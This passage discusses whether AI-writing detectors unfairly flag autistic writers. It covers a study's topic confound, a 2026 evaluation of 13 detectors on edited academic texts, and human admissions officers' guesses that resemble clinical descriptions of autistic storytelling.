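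The detector may have been reacting partly to the topic of the posts rather than their style, because the researchers removed posts mentioning autism from the general group to keep autistic writers out of it. They suspect that the true difference is larger, since each group probably included some people who belonged in the other. That follows only if the difference came from autistic style rather than topic. Some of the newer posts may also have been written with AI.

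The result may not apply to the detectors that schools use now. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 of them on 135,389 pairs of academic documents, before and after professional editing. Editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and for seven the change was large enough to matter in practice. A detector's score can change with style even when the author and content stay the same, but one detector's bias doesn't predict another's. A better test for autistic writers would use several current detectors to compare writing on the same subjects by people with known diagnoses.

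Getting rid of AI detectors would not end the accusations, because people also guess whether a text was written by AI. Chambers and Kelley describe a university admissions officer who looked for signs of AI writing that closely resembled clinical descriptions of how autistic people tell stories. An autistic applicant who knows this might ask ChatGPT to make her essay sound more human, and a detector could then correctly flag the essay as containing AI text.
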